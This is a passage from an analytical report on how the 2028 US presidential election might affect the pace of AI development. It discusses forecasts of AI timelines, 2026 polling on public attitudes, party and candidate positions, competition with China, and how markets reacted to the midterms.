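The first row comes from Metaculus (2023), and the 61% for a Democratic win is also from Metaculus. The other rows come from Manifold's *Will an American presidential candidate in 2028 run on a platform* and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. None of these questions is about how fast AI would advance under either party. They are also old for this subject, since the two 2025 forecasts predate the September 2026 pledges.

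Scenario studies come closer to showing how an election could change the pace of AI. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had forecasters and experts work through four scenarios for 2030 to find which policies would most reduce that risk. The exercise varied the policies and scenarios but not the party in power, so it can't show how likely each policy is under each party.

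Even a good conditional forecast might not measure an election's effect on the pace of AI. Suppose a serious AI accident in 2028 made voters choose a new party and also made companies slow down. Forecasters would correctly predict slower progress if that party won, even though its victory did not cause the slowdown.

### Timelines and the next presidency

How much the 2028 election matters depends partly on whether the most important advances come before or after it, and forecasts of their timing differ by decades.

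| Forecast | Date | Compared with January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest claims for AI that can train its own successor without help | Summer 2027 | A year and a half before |
| AIs that program AIs (Metaculus, August 2025) | April 2028 | Nine months before |
| First general AI system (Metaculus, February 2026) | April 2033 | Four years after |
| AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job (median superforecaster and expert, spring 2026) | 2047 and 2050 | 18 and 21 years after |

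Hashim and colleagues present the first claim as the extreme end of current opinion. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* combines forecasts from about 1,800 people, who list strong US regulation and permit delays among the factors that could change the date. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and is conditional on such AI arriving this century.

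The slowest forecasts deserve some suspicion. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. But AI may have advanced faster in mathematics than in office work, where companies also have to reorganize around the technology.

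If the early dates are right, the next president will take office too late to change the pace, and the people who could change it are Trump and the Congress that convenes in January 2027. If the late dates are right, four or five more presidential elections will be held after the 2028 election and before those dates. Policies that work slowly, such as university grants and immigration, would then have time to affect the pace, though they would make little difference in a race that ends in 2028.

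The growth rate also makes delays in lawmaking matter more. McGuire writes that the best models will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election if their capabilities keep doubling every four months. At that rate, models would improve more than twentyfold during the 18 months before most of SAFE took effect. These multiples describe scores on particular tests, mainly the length of the tasks that models can finish, so a twentyfold improvement doesn't mean that AI will be 20 times as useful.

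### What voters want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The share choosing "too fast" was higher among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). The margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the Republican figure is close to an even split. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation.

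Voters don't clearly prefer either party on AI. In the same survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. About two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). He has resisted calls for a slowdown because of competition with China.

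Other polls find similar opinions. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the voters surveyed said AI was moving too fast. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that just over half of respondents opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Opinions on AI may not decide many votes. In June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily with them. The two questions aren't comparable, because a voter can care about a new data center nearby without ranking AI among the top national issues. On election day,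 42% of registered voters called limiting data centers very important or their most important issue (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*).

The next president's AI policy may depend as much on the primaries as on which party wins. In June 2026 Metaculus gave Gavin Newsom a 26% chance of becoming the Democratic nominee and Ocasio-Cortez 10%. Newsom signed California's reporting law as governor, while Ocasio-Cortez wants to freeze data center construction. The likely Republican candidates include Vice President JD Vance, who thinks heavy regulation would help China. Stokel-Walker notes that Vance also distrusts the big AI companies and called their requests for regulation a possible "Trojan horse." A Vance presidency might therefore leave the companies free to build while opposing them in other ways.

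### Will elections matter more?

McGuire argues that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, and expects job losses and other disruptions to create enough political pressure to end the current light regulation. McGuire also argues that the longer Washington waits, the more likely it is to write hasty rules during a crisis, which could damage US companies without protecting the public. On this view, a new government in 2029 could sharply speed up or slow AI development.

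Competition with China is the main reason to doubt that a future president would slow AI. A president who slows US companies risks letting Chinese ones catch up, and Trump and Vance both give this as a reason for restraint. McGuire argues that strict controls on chips and other technology would preserve the US lead and so leave room for domestic rules. That would work only if the controls hold, and the reports of banned chips at Moonshot suggest that some chips get through. Forecasters also gave a treaty with China only a slim chance, which makes the problem harder.

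The parties may also end up closer together than their speeches suggest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks, despite a sharp swing in federal politics. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue. If both parties adopt similar rules, the election will have little effect on the pace of AI, even if the rules slow it considerably.

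Private funding should protect AI from cuts in government budgets, but private investors can also react to elections faster than a government can. Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, two months before the new Congress could vote. The leading cloud companies are about to spend more on data centers than they earn, so they will depend more on investors who watch elections.

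However, other news that week may have contributed to the fall in share prices, and the fall doesn't show that companies cut spending. Investors were still willing to pay for frontier AI about two weeks later, when Anthropic made its $1.3 trillion stock market debut. Company spending plans for 2027 will be a better test. If developers cut them because they expect strict rules, the 2026 election will have slowed AI before any of the bills became law.
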